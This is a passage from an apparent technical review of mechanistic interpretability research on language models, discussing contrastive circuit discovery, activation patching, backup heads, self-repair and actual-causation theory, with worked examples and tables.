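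For sycophancy, the method failed completely when the comparison set was ordinary text. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the comparison texts were Wikipedia articles, so the edges that distinguished the two sets could reflect the question format. Similarly, Tuomi found that heat distinguished the hot-dog prompt from the cold-dog prompt without affecting what came next. The contrast has to keep constant whatever isn't supposed to be part of the explanation. When Saadatinia and colleagues looked for features involved in refusing harmful requests, they kept the topic constant by comparing the same request with and without an instruction that made the model comply.

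The edges show which features were active together, which Saadatinia and colleagues say only approximates causal influence, so the overlap of 0.07 doesn't mean that 93% of the causes changed. When they randomly divided the toxicity data again without changing its source, the overlap with the original circuit still fell to 0.43, so some instability would have occurred anyway.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

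In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why low overlap between circuits is poor evidence that a model works in different ways. They studied a copying task in which the input is a sequence of tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the sequence again. The model has to give the token that came next the first time. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

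On average, circuits for tokens of different frequency had an edge overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. But repeated extractions for the same frequency overlapped by only 0.013 to 0.032 more. To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to every condition and added those found for only one. These extra edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

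These tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules. Their method then found circuits that differed in both function and edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used only one type of altered prompt, replacing the repeated tokens with random ones of similar frequency, so their results don't show that a different contrast would reveal the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tests this more directly in a model of protein sequences, by finding circuits with four kinds of altered sequence and testing each circuit with the other kinds. The choice affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected the underlying mechanism. For the store task, however, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues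 found systematically different circuits for different sentence templates. That study also found that a name mover head can carry different internal signals while keeping its general role. Whether that counts as one mechanism depends on whether we describe it by the head's role or by the signals it uses.

The size of the units also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models on six tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and the store task. They used 1,000 examples per task and defined each example's circuit as the highest-scoring 10% of units. A task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in the circuits of at least half its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons.

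| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

The larger units gave consistent circuits that weren't specific to a task, while the neurons gave specific circuits that varied from example to example. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. Removing the neuron circuit for the store task left accuracy unchanged, so specificity didn't guarantee that a circuit mattered.

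An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and the whole block may get a high score if a few of them respond to the difference between two prompts. This may be why contrasting prompts did so little to separate the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. The removal test also left out the contrasts used to find the circuits. It set the components' outputs to zero and counted any wrong token as a failure, so removing a block that the model needs for every task would cause failures. Replacing the outputs with averages gave similar results, but any wrong token still counted as a failure.

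Li and Subramani also compared two ways of scoring the larger units. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the main method's circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which is a stronger reason for caution than the effect of any single template.

### Tracing information without templates

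Ferrando and Voita object to patching because people have to design the templates, which limits it to behaviours for which someone has written suitable pairs of prompts. Their alternative, information flow routes, works on any prediction:

1. Start with the model's final vector at the last position.
2. Split it into the vectors that add up to it, such as those from the attention heads and the MLP.
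3. Score each of these vectors by how close it is to the total, and keep those that score above a threshold.
4. Move back to the earlier vectors that the remaining contributions came from, and repeat.

If z is one contribution and y is the total, the score is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (sum of the proximities of all contributions)

Suppose the total is (3, 1), the sum of the contributions (3, 0) and (0, 1). The total's length on this measure is 4. The first contribution is 1 away from the total and the second is 3 away, so their proximities are 3 and 1 and their importances are 75% and 25%. A contribution pointing opposite to the total would score zero.

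The method took 5 seconds to find a circuit for the store task from 50 examples, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for an automated patching method. It found most of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified, and several others active on almost every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three unrelated names. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, similarly notes that the method needs no matched prompts but tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

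Someone who thinks explanations need foils could object that such a trace doesn't answer a definite question. The final vector determines the logits of all 50,000 or so tokens, so the trace is the same whether we want to know why the output was "Mary" rather than "John" or "Mary" rather than "the". In the invented network, the trace could include both A and G without showing which contrast each one explains. The method does implicitly compare each component with one that writes nothing, because ‖y‖₁ in the formula is the distance between the total and zero, and proximity measures how much closer a contribution is to the total than zero is.

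A trace can list candidate components for text that has no template, which patching between matched prompts can't do. But a list that includes every generic component still needs narrowing down, and Ferrando and Voita did this by bringing back a contrast. Templates are artificial, which is a reason to test several contrasts, but at least one is still needed.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove the second situation from the search for circuits but not from the test. To find a circuit, they compare the model's gradients, which show how its error would change if its weights changed, across paraphrases of the same prompt and look for patterns that persist. On the store task, the ten highest-ranked attention heads all belonged to the published circuit. However, their definition of a task still includes a measure such as the logit difference, and they test a circuit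 by replacing its activations with ones from altered prompts.

### Graphs for a single output token

Attribution graphs do not seem to require a choice of foil, because they trace how a model's internal features contributed to a particular output token. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the transcoders behind this approach, which replace MLP layers with more interpretable features. For example, in a sentence about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan and sport might combine to activate one for basketball.

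Suppose we draw such a graph for the logit of "Mary" alone. Adding the same number to every token's logit doesn't change any of the probabilities, so a feature could make a large contribution to this logit without affecting the output. To explain the output, we have to compare the logit with other tokens' logits. We could compare it with the average logit, which makes the average token the foil, or use the log-probability, which weights the possible foils by their probabilities, as with word scores.

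The next table shows how much two of the invented network's heads contribute to "Mary" on different measures. Each figure is how much the measure falls when we set the head to 0 while holding B at 0.

| What the graph explains | A | G |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 3 | 2 |
| "Mary" minus the average of the three logits | 2 | 1.33 |
| "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | 0 |
| "Mary" minus "the" | 3 | 4 |

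The graph for "Mary" alone gives G two-thirds as much credit as A. That would mislead someone who expected "John", because G did nothing to favour "Mary" over "John". If the contributions to each logit are additive, we can draw a second graph for "John" and subtract it from the first. Readers could therefore choose a foil afterwards if they had a graph for each plausible token, but the winning token's graph alone would not be enough.

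## Why testing components one at a time misses causes

A foil only helps us choose among causes that an experiment has already found. The usual experiment changes one component and lets the rest of the model respond. In the invented network, this test misses head A because B takes over. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the problem is general, because ablating or patching a single component is a but-for test and interpretability research inherits two of that test's weaknesses. The test misses causes that have substitutes, and even when every link in a chain passes it, the first event may not be a cause of the last.

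### Causes with substitutes

Suppose two neurons each raise the activation of a third, which produces the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. The third neuron's activation levels off, so either of the first two alone raises it almost as far as both together. Ablating just one therefore changes very little, and a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Mueller compares this to Suzy's and Billy's rocks hitting the bottle at the same moment. In a more realistic version, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and the third predicts names of countries. The first two may seem interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, and only more varied prompts would show that they respond to different things.

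Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, and says that simple ablation would find the component that acted but not its backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, as B does, ablating either head alone changes nothing, so ablation finds neither. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, it has missed one cause, the head that acted, because the inactive backup didn't cause anything. The backup still matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will behave after an edit.

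In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one makes a measurable difference. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes a case between these two. It examines how models that take both images and text respond when a picture conflicts with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer that fits prior knowledge. Ablating all of them changed some of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single head's ablation would have changed the answer. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

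Yet ablating individual heads lowered the favoured answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Likewise, taking one vote from a candidate who wins 11–0 reduces the lead but doesn't change the winner. A test of single heads therefore misses these causes if it measures only the answer, which is overdetermined, but detects them if it measures the margin.

A network's effects are matters of degree, and researchers can measure them that way. But Mueller argues that they usually then keep only the components that score above a threshold, which turns the degrees back into yes-or-no judgments. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search that misses redundant causes will also be biased against those kinds, which would be a reason not to accept a few missed components in exchange for a faster search.

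### Links that don't form a chain

In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Like the story of the two doctors, this shows that but-for dependence, which ablation tests for, isn't transitive. Halpern and Pearl report that Hall concluded there are two kinds of causation: production, which is transitive, and dependence, which isn't.

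Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, works out when such chains hold. Suppose X₁ = x₁ is a but-for cause of X₂ = x₂, which is a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃. Then X₁ = x₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃ exactly when some alternative values meet two conditions:

setting X₁ = x₁′ gives X₂ = x₂′

setting X₁ = x₁′ and X₂ = x₂′ gives X₃ = x₃′, which differs from x₃

The boulder doesn't cause the hiker's survival because, without it, the hiker doesn't duck and still lives. In another of Halpern's examples, the first event also doesn't cause the outcome, but for a different reason. A dog bites Jim's right hand, so he presses the button that detonates a bomb with his left. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the button caused the explosion. But the only alternative to the bite is no bite, in which case he presses the button with his right hand and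 the bomb still explodes.

Halpern thinks people expect causation to be transitive because everyday chains, such as one billiard ball hitting another, usually meet these conditions. Mueller expects that neural networks usually don't. Many neurons feed into each neuron, so a single input neuron rarely controls its value, and the number of alternative routes between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Mueller makes an exception for bottlenecks that all the information must pass through, and suggests that the whole residual stream at the end of a layer is one.

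In the dog-bite example, pressing the button is the only route from the bite to the explosion, yet the bite doesn't cause the explosion. So a bottleneck alone doesn't make causation transitive. Similarly, a head can change the residual stream, and some change to the stream would alter the output, even if the head's own change doesn't. Halpern's guarantee for bottlenecks also requires that changing the first variable can give the middle one any of its possible values, which no single head can do to the whole stream.

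Mueller gives an example of this in a circuit from Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists with the next number. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a layer-3 feature for succession with nothing leading into it, because the search had left out features that mattered only to other features. Mueller repeated the search with the succession feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit included first-layer features for particular numbers, which fed features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbers in a certain citation format, which may reflect the sample of text more than they reflect counting.

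This one example illustrates that the questions "What caused the model to output 4?" and "What caused the succession feature to activate?" can have different answers, even if that feature is among the causes of the output. Mueller therefore recommends reading an edge in a circuit as a claim about the two components it joins, not about anything downstream.

### Early evidence of self-repair

The original study of the store task had already found evidence that models compensate for missing components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so would reward a model for having substitutes.

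McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The total effect is the change in the top token's logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers respond. The direct effect is the change when they make the same replacement but keep every other layer's output at its original value.

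For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing it should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there directly contributed two points, ablating it would make it seem to contribute only 0.6.

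Later attention layers took over some of the missing layer's work, but that explained only part of the compensation. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. These MLPs aren't backups, because they don't do the missing layer's work, but by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all the compensation.

More recent work shows that this kind of opposition is common in undisturbed models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When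 the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also removes much of the next layer's correction, so the experiment measures the combined effect of two changes that partly cancel. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results for the store circuit may understate how much layers oppose each other in other models.

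### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

Noising and denoising both switch a component M between the same two activations, M(a) and M(a′). In noising the rest of the model processes the original prompt, and in denoising it processes the altered one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, defines the difference between the two results as the interaction effect. Calculating it takes four runs of the model:

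noising − denoising = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. If the interaction is zero, the component makes the same difference in both settings. The next table applies the formula to head A in four invented structures. A and C are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, while B always responds to A.

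| Output Y | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(A, C): either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A × C: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(A, B), with B = 1 − A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda had already described the second and third rows as OR and AND gates. Noising misses the inputs of an OR gate, and denoising misses the inputs of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that OR gates cause circuit searches to leave out mechanisms and to find different circuits from one search to the next.

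The last row has the same perfect backup as the invented network, and A is an actual cause of the output being 1, with B as the witness. But the effects of noising and denoising are both zero, and so is the interaction, because the backup responds in the same way on both prompts. The interaction can therefore reveal some kinds of redundancy but miss a textbook case of preemption.

In a transformer some interaction is generally unavoidable because of the residual stream. A head's output enters the stream alongside everything that reaches the same point by other routes, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. For a head, the bypass consists of what earlier layers wrote and what the other heads in its layer are adding. Later layers receive only the sum. Let z′ be that sum on the altered prompt, and let δ_M and δ_B be the amounts by which the component and the bypass change between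 the two prompts. If Ψ is the function that turns the stream into the logit difference, the interaction is

Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) + Ψ(z′) = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four points. It measures how sharply the later computation curves there. For example, suppose the stream is a single number, with Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. The four terms give 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2, so the right-hand side is also 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

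The interaction is zero if the component's output is the same on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively. Attention and MLPs aren't additive in general, and changing the prompt normally changes the bypass too. The interaction should be small near the end of the model, where little computation remains. The store circuit results are consistent with this, since the three circuit heads in the last layer have the three smallest interactions of all 26, between 0.002 and 0.021.

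### Which heads each measure misses

The size of the problem depends heavily on the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by noising and by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where a researcher could use either measure. It was 0.15 for the store task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

They examined the store task most closely in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. They made each altered prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones. The table shows some of the attention heads and their ranks among all 144.

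| Head | Group | Denoising | Rank | Noising | Rank | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
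| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |

Noising undervalues the name movers. Putting the original output of head 9.9 into the altered run adds 2.575 to the logit difference, but noising the head, which replaces its output in the original run, removes only 0.294 because the rest of the model offsets most of the loss. Head 9.6 copies the right name, but removing it improves the average result, so a search based on noising would rank it third from last. Noising also lowers the ranks of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, from between 4 and 12 to between 15 and 128.

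Denoising undervalues the heads that help the name movers find the right name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. These heads only signal where to look, which doesn't help when "Mary" is missing from the altered prompt.

Choosing more similar prompts makes the two rankings agree but doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers altered the prompts by exchanging tokens symmetrically, the interactions almost disappeared. But noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second, because the interaction had been the evidence that these heads mattered.

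Groups of heads interact too. Here, ablating a head means replacing its output at every position with its output on the altered prompt. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating all the heads leaves the final position exactly as it is on the altered prompt, which normally mentions neither name, so 3.68 is probably close to the model's entire preference for the right name. Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference further because the other 118 heads then favour the wrong name. Ablating those 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so no single figure for their contribution would be right in both settings.

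### Three backups that don't back anything up

If a head is a backup for the name movers, ablating it should matter more after the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. The second column gives each head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole. The other columns give the head's noising effect before and after the researchers ablated the three name movers.

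| Head | Interaction | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

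Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have almost the same effect with or without the name movers. They are three of the four heads in the group that look most like name movers, so their label probably reflects the selection method. Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers and took the eight remaining heads with the largest direct effects on the output. This method selects heads with large effects after the knockout, whether or not those effects have grown, so it would include a head that had been copying "Mary" all along.

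The architecture also prevents head 9.0 from changing its output when the name movers are knocked out, because two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next one. The same is true of head 9.7. Either head could still matter more after the knockout if later layers used its output differently.

A head's interaction (second column) poorly predicts its response to the loss of the name movers (last column). Head 10.10 has the most negative interaction in the table but doesn't respond, while head 11.2 has almost no interaction and responds most. A single head's interaction combines its relations with every other part of the model, so we can't use it to identify which component backs up which.

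If these heads aren't backups, something else must explain why knocking out the name movers has so little effect. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, seems to be part of the explanation. It normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but once the name movers are gone it raises it by 0.27. That swing of about 1.5 is larger than any change in the table. Much of what looks like substitution may therefore come from components no longer opposing the answer, as with the late MLPs in Chinchilla.

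### Which failures are preemption?

McGrath and colleagues suggested that Halpern's work on actual causation might settle whether a layer or its substitutes are responsible for an output. The main experimental tests correspond fairly closely to different versions of the definition:

| Test | What the other components do | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | Respond to the change in the original run | But-for test, with one alternative value |
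| Denoising | Start from their values in the altered run | A witness with values it didn't actually have, which only the older versions allow |
| Direct effect | Keep their actual values | The modified version, with every other component in the witness |

The attention layers in Chinchilla that take over when an earlier layer is removed fit preemption well. The earlier layer has a direct effect, the later layer contributes more when the earlier one is missing, and holding the later layer at its actual value reveals what the earlier one did. If losing the earlier layer's contribution would then have been enough to change the output, that layer is an actual cause, while the later layer's extra contribution is not, because it did not occur in the actual run. In the store circuit, head 10.2 is the clearest candidate for this kind of backup, and even its effect grows by only 0.26.

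Heads 10.10 and 10.1 are simply additional contributors. The duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads, by contrast, depend on one another in series. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that supply it, removing either head makes the other matter less. Noising finds these heads without any witness and only denoising misses them, so they don't show that the but-for test fails.

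The hardest case for the definition is opposition, where a later component counteracts an earlier one. Suppose a layer adds two points to "Mary" and a later MLP responds by taking two points away. If we remove the layer while holding the MLP's response fixed, "Mary" loses two points and may fall below "John". The modified definition would then count the layer as a cause of "Mary", even though the layer's effect and the response it triggers cancel out. The same structure appears in the example of the assassin who adds poison only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. A large direct effect with a small total effect could mean either preemption or such cancellation, and only preemption clearly supports the claim that ablation missed an important cause.

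Measuring only direct effects can also miss real causes. Induction heads act through other heads, so holding all the others fixed would hide their influence on the output. A component that works through later heads and also has a backup could fail both the noising test and the direct-effect test. To find it, an experimenter would have to hold only the backup fixed.

All these figures are also averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the denoising effect varies so much between prompts that its standard deviation is larger than its average. Head 9.6 may be a but-for cause of "Mary" on one prompt and make "Mary" less likely on another, so a claim about one run requires a test on that run.

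Sometimes the published results don't settle which kind of dependence is present. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered their measure by 0.374 and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the two separate effects combined. The second MLP may do more when the first is missing, which would be preemption, or both may always do overlapping work, which would be closer to overdetermination. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the first while holding the second at its actual value. The same question applies to all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, so methods like Gong and colleagues' start with components already identified and look for whatever compensates for them.

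## Circuit methods that take backup components into account

If a researcher already knows which heads normally do a job, one way to find their backups is to remove those heads and see which others start to matter. Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set of primary heads, S, and scores every other head u as follows:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits, z.
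2. Ablate u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u) = z − z_u.
3. Ablate S instead and save the new logits, z_S.
4. Ablate u as well as S and record the further change, δ(u | S) = z_S − z_(S and u).
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

The size of a change is its variance across tokens, weighted by the probability p_i that the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts:

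size of δ = Σ_i p_i (δ_i − δ̄)², where δ̄ = Σ_i p_i δ_i

A change that raises or lowers every logit equally therefore has a size of zero.

In the invented network, suppose S contains only head A. Ablating B in the intact network changes nothing, but once A is ablated, ablating B lowers the "Mary" logit by three points. The size of that change, 1.19, is B's score. Ablating G changes the logits by the same amounts with or without A, so G scores zero even though it matters in both cases.

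Gong and colleagues prove that a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model aren't always enough to identify a backup. They construct a backup and a useless head that match on all three measures and differ only after the primary heads are removed. They also prove that the change in a head's ablation effect after this removal equals the sum of its interactions with every combination of the removed heads. With three name movers there are seven combinations, and the method captures the total interaction without testing each one.

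### The backups for the store sentence

When Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after the ablation.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
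| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution tripled, but the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more. This agrees with the earlier evidence that much of the apparent substitution comes from heads that stop opposing the right answer.

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a known backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

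| How the heads are ranked | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |

Ranking heads by growth works much better than ranking them by their effect in either state, but its success depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the average ROC-AUC was only 0.40.

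The last row of the table weakens the case for removing anything, because backups can be found nearly as well in the intact model by looking for heads that tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers. This works partly because all eight known backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, correlation scores 0.776 and growth scores 0.909.

Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight heads with the highest growth are known backups. Some of the other four may be unlabelled backups, and three of the original labels are doubtful. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of backups without removing any heads from the model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of them on the original list, and ranking heads by growth identified these five with a ROC-AUC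 of 0.983.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 12 further tests, the researchers compared each head's growth with how much of the recovery depended on it. The two measures agreed in 11 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Why the answer survives

A dormant backup isn't a cause of the model's actual output, so conditional co-ablation instead explains why the model still outputs "Mary" after someone removes the name movers. The backup is active in that run and can therefore be an actual cause of the output.

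The method can still help explain the original output by suggesting which heads to use as a witness. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding selected heads at their original outputs, so those heads could not compensate. This applies the modified Halpern–Pearl test to the logit difference.

| Eight heads held fixed | Further fall in logit difference | What remains |
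|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.29 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 2.02 |
| Known backups | 0.57 | 1.72 |
| Highest growth | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Highest correlation with the name movers | 1.97 | 0.32 |

"Mary" still leads "John" in every row, so on average none of these witnesses shows that the name movers caused "Mary" to outscore "John". Some witnesses might show this on individual prompts, particularly those using the last group, which leaves an average lead of only 0.32. Gong and colleagues want to identify the backups, so they don't treat a larger fall in the lead as a better result, and by their other tests the last group matches the known backups less well. But the Halpern–Pearl definition requires only that some witness exist, and the last group is the most promising candidate.

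### Pinning components during a patch

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, build witnesses into activation patching itself. Let M be the components to patch and W a set of components downstream of them. The noising effect of M with W as the witness is

noising effect with witness = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The components in M take their values from the altered prompt, while those in W stay at their values on the original prompt. The denoising version starts from the altered prompt and pins W there:

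denoising effect with witness = Y(a′, M(a), W(a′)) − Y(a′)

Suppose A in the invented network is active on the original prompt but not on the altered one. Noising A alone then doesn't change the margin between "Mary" and "John", but noising A while we pin B changes it by 3.

A researcher rarely knows in advance which components to pin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many choices, as in Urbaniak and colleagues' Probabilistic Causal Impact:

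score = average of the effect over random choices of M and W

For each choice, they patch M, pin W and let everything else respond. Patching several components together can also reveal redundancy, because a primary head and its backup may both be in M. But this fails in the invented network, where B is active on the altered prompt. Patching A and B together from that prompt leaves B supplying the three points, so only pinning B reveals what A did.

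For the store task, witnesses reverse the ranking of the name movers and their backups:

| Group | Noising effect | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Under the actual-cause standard, we would expect the heads that contributed most to the output to score highest, as they do here. The backups still score 0.60, which makes sense if several of them contribute to the ordinary output. These scores are averages, so they don't show what caused "Mary" in any one run.

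### Learning which heads to patch together

Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, which learns which combinations are worth testing:

1. Give every head a number, starting at zero, that controls how likely the method is to select it.
2. Add random noise to these numbers and select the k heads with the highest totals as M.
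3. Randomly choose a fixed share of the components downstream of M to pin. This share can be none, half or all.
4. Measure the effect of patching M on a batch of prompt pairs, and repeat this for several choices of M.
5. Adjust the heads' numbers by gradient descent so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
6. Repeat with smaller and smaller values of k. For GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1.

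Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and smaller sets then help separate them. The researchers compare this to the puzzle of finding one odd ball among twelve with three weighings on a balance. They rank the heads by adding up each head's gradients over the whole run, with a limit on how much any single step can count. They don't use the heads' final numbers because the training procedure rescales each head's updates, which hides how large its effects were.

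Training time doesn't depend on the number of heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. On the two smaller models tested, training was slower than noising.

### Necessity and task specificity

Researchers most often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they patch everything outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a measure of necessity, which they call kill:

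kill = (fall from patching the circuit) / (fall from patching every candidate head)

Kill can exceed 1. It would be 1.29 in the earlier experiment where patching the store circuit did more damage than patching every head.

A circuit might have a high kill only because it contains heads that the model needs for everything. A third measure, called net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

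Suppose patching a circuit removes 80% of the model's performance on the store task, 30% on a second task and 10% on a third, and improves performance on a fourth. Net is 0.8 − (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. The improvement counts as zero, so it can't cancel out damage elsewhere. Because net subtracts the average damage to the other tasks, it has a contrastive element that kill lacks. If a head supports every task equally, removing it doesn't explain why the model failed at the store task rather than at the others.

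Each measure gives a separate value for each circuit size. The researchers cap each value at 1 and average over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the sizes from 1 to 2 heads count as much as those from 10 to 20. This rewards rankings that put the most important heads first.

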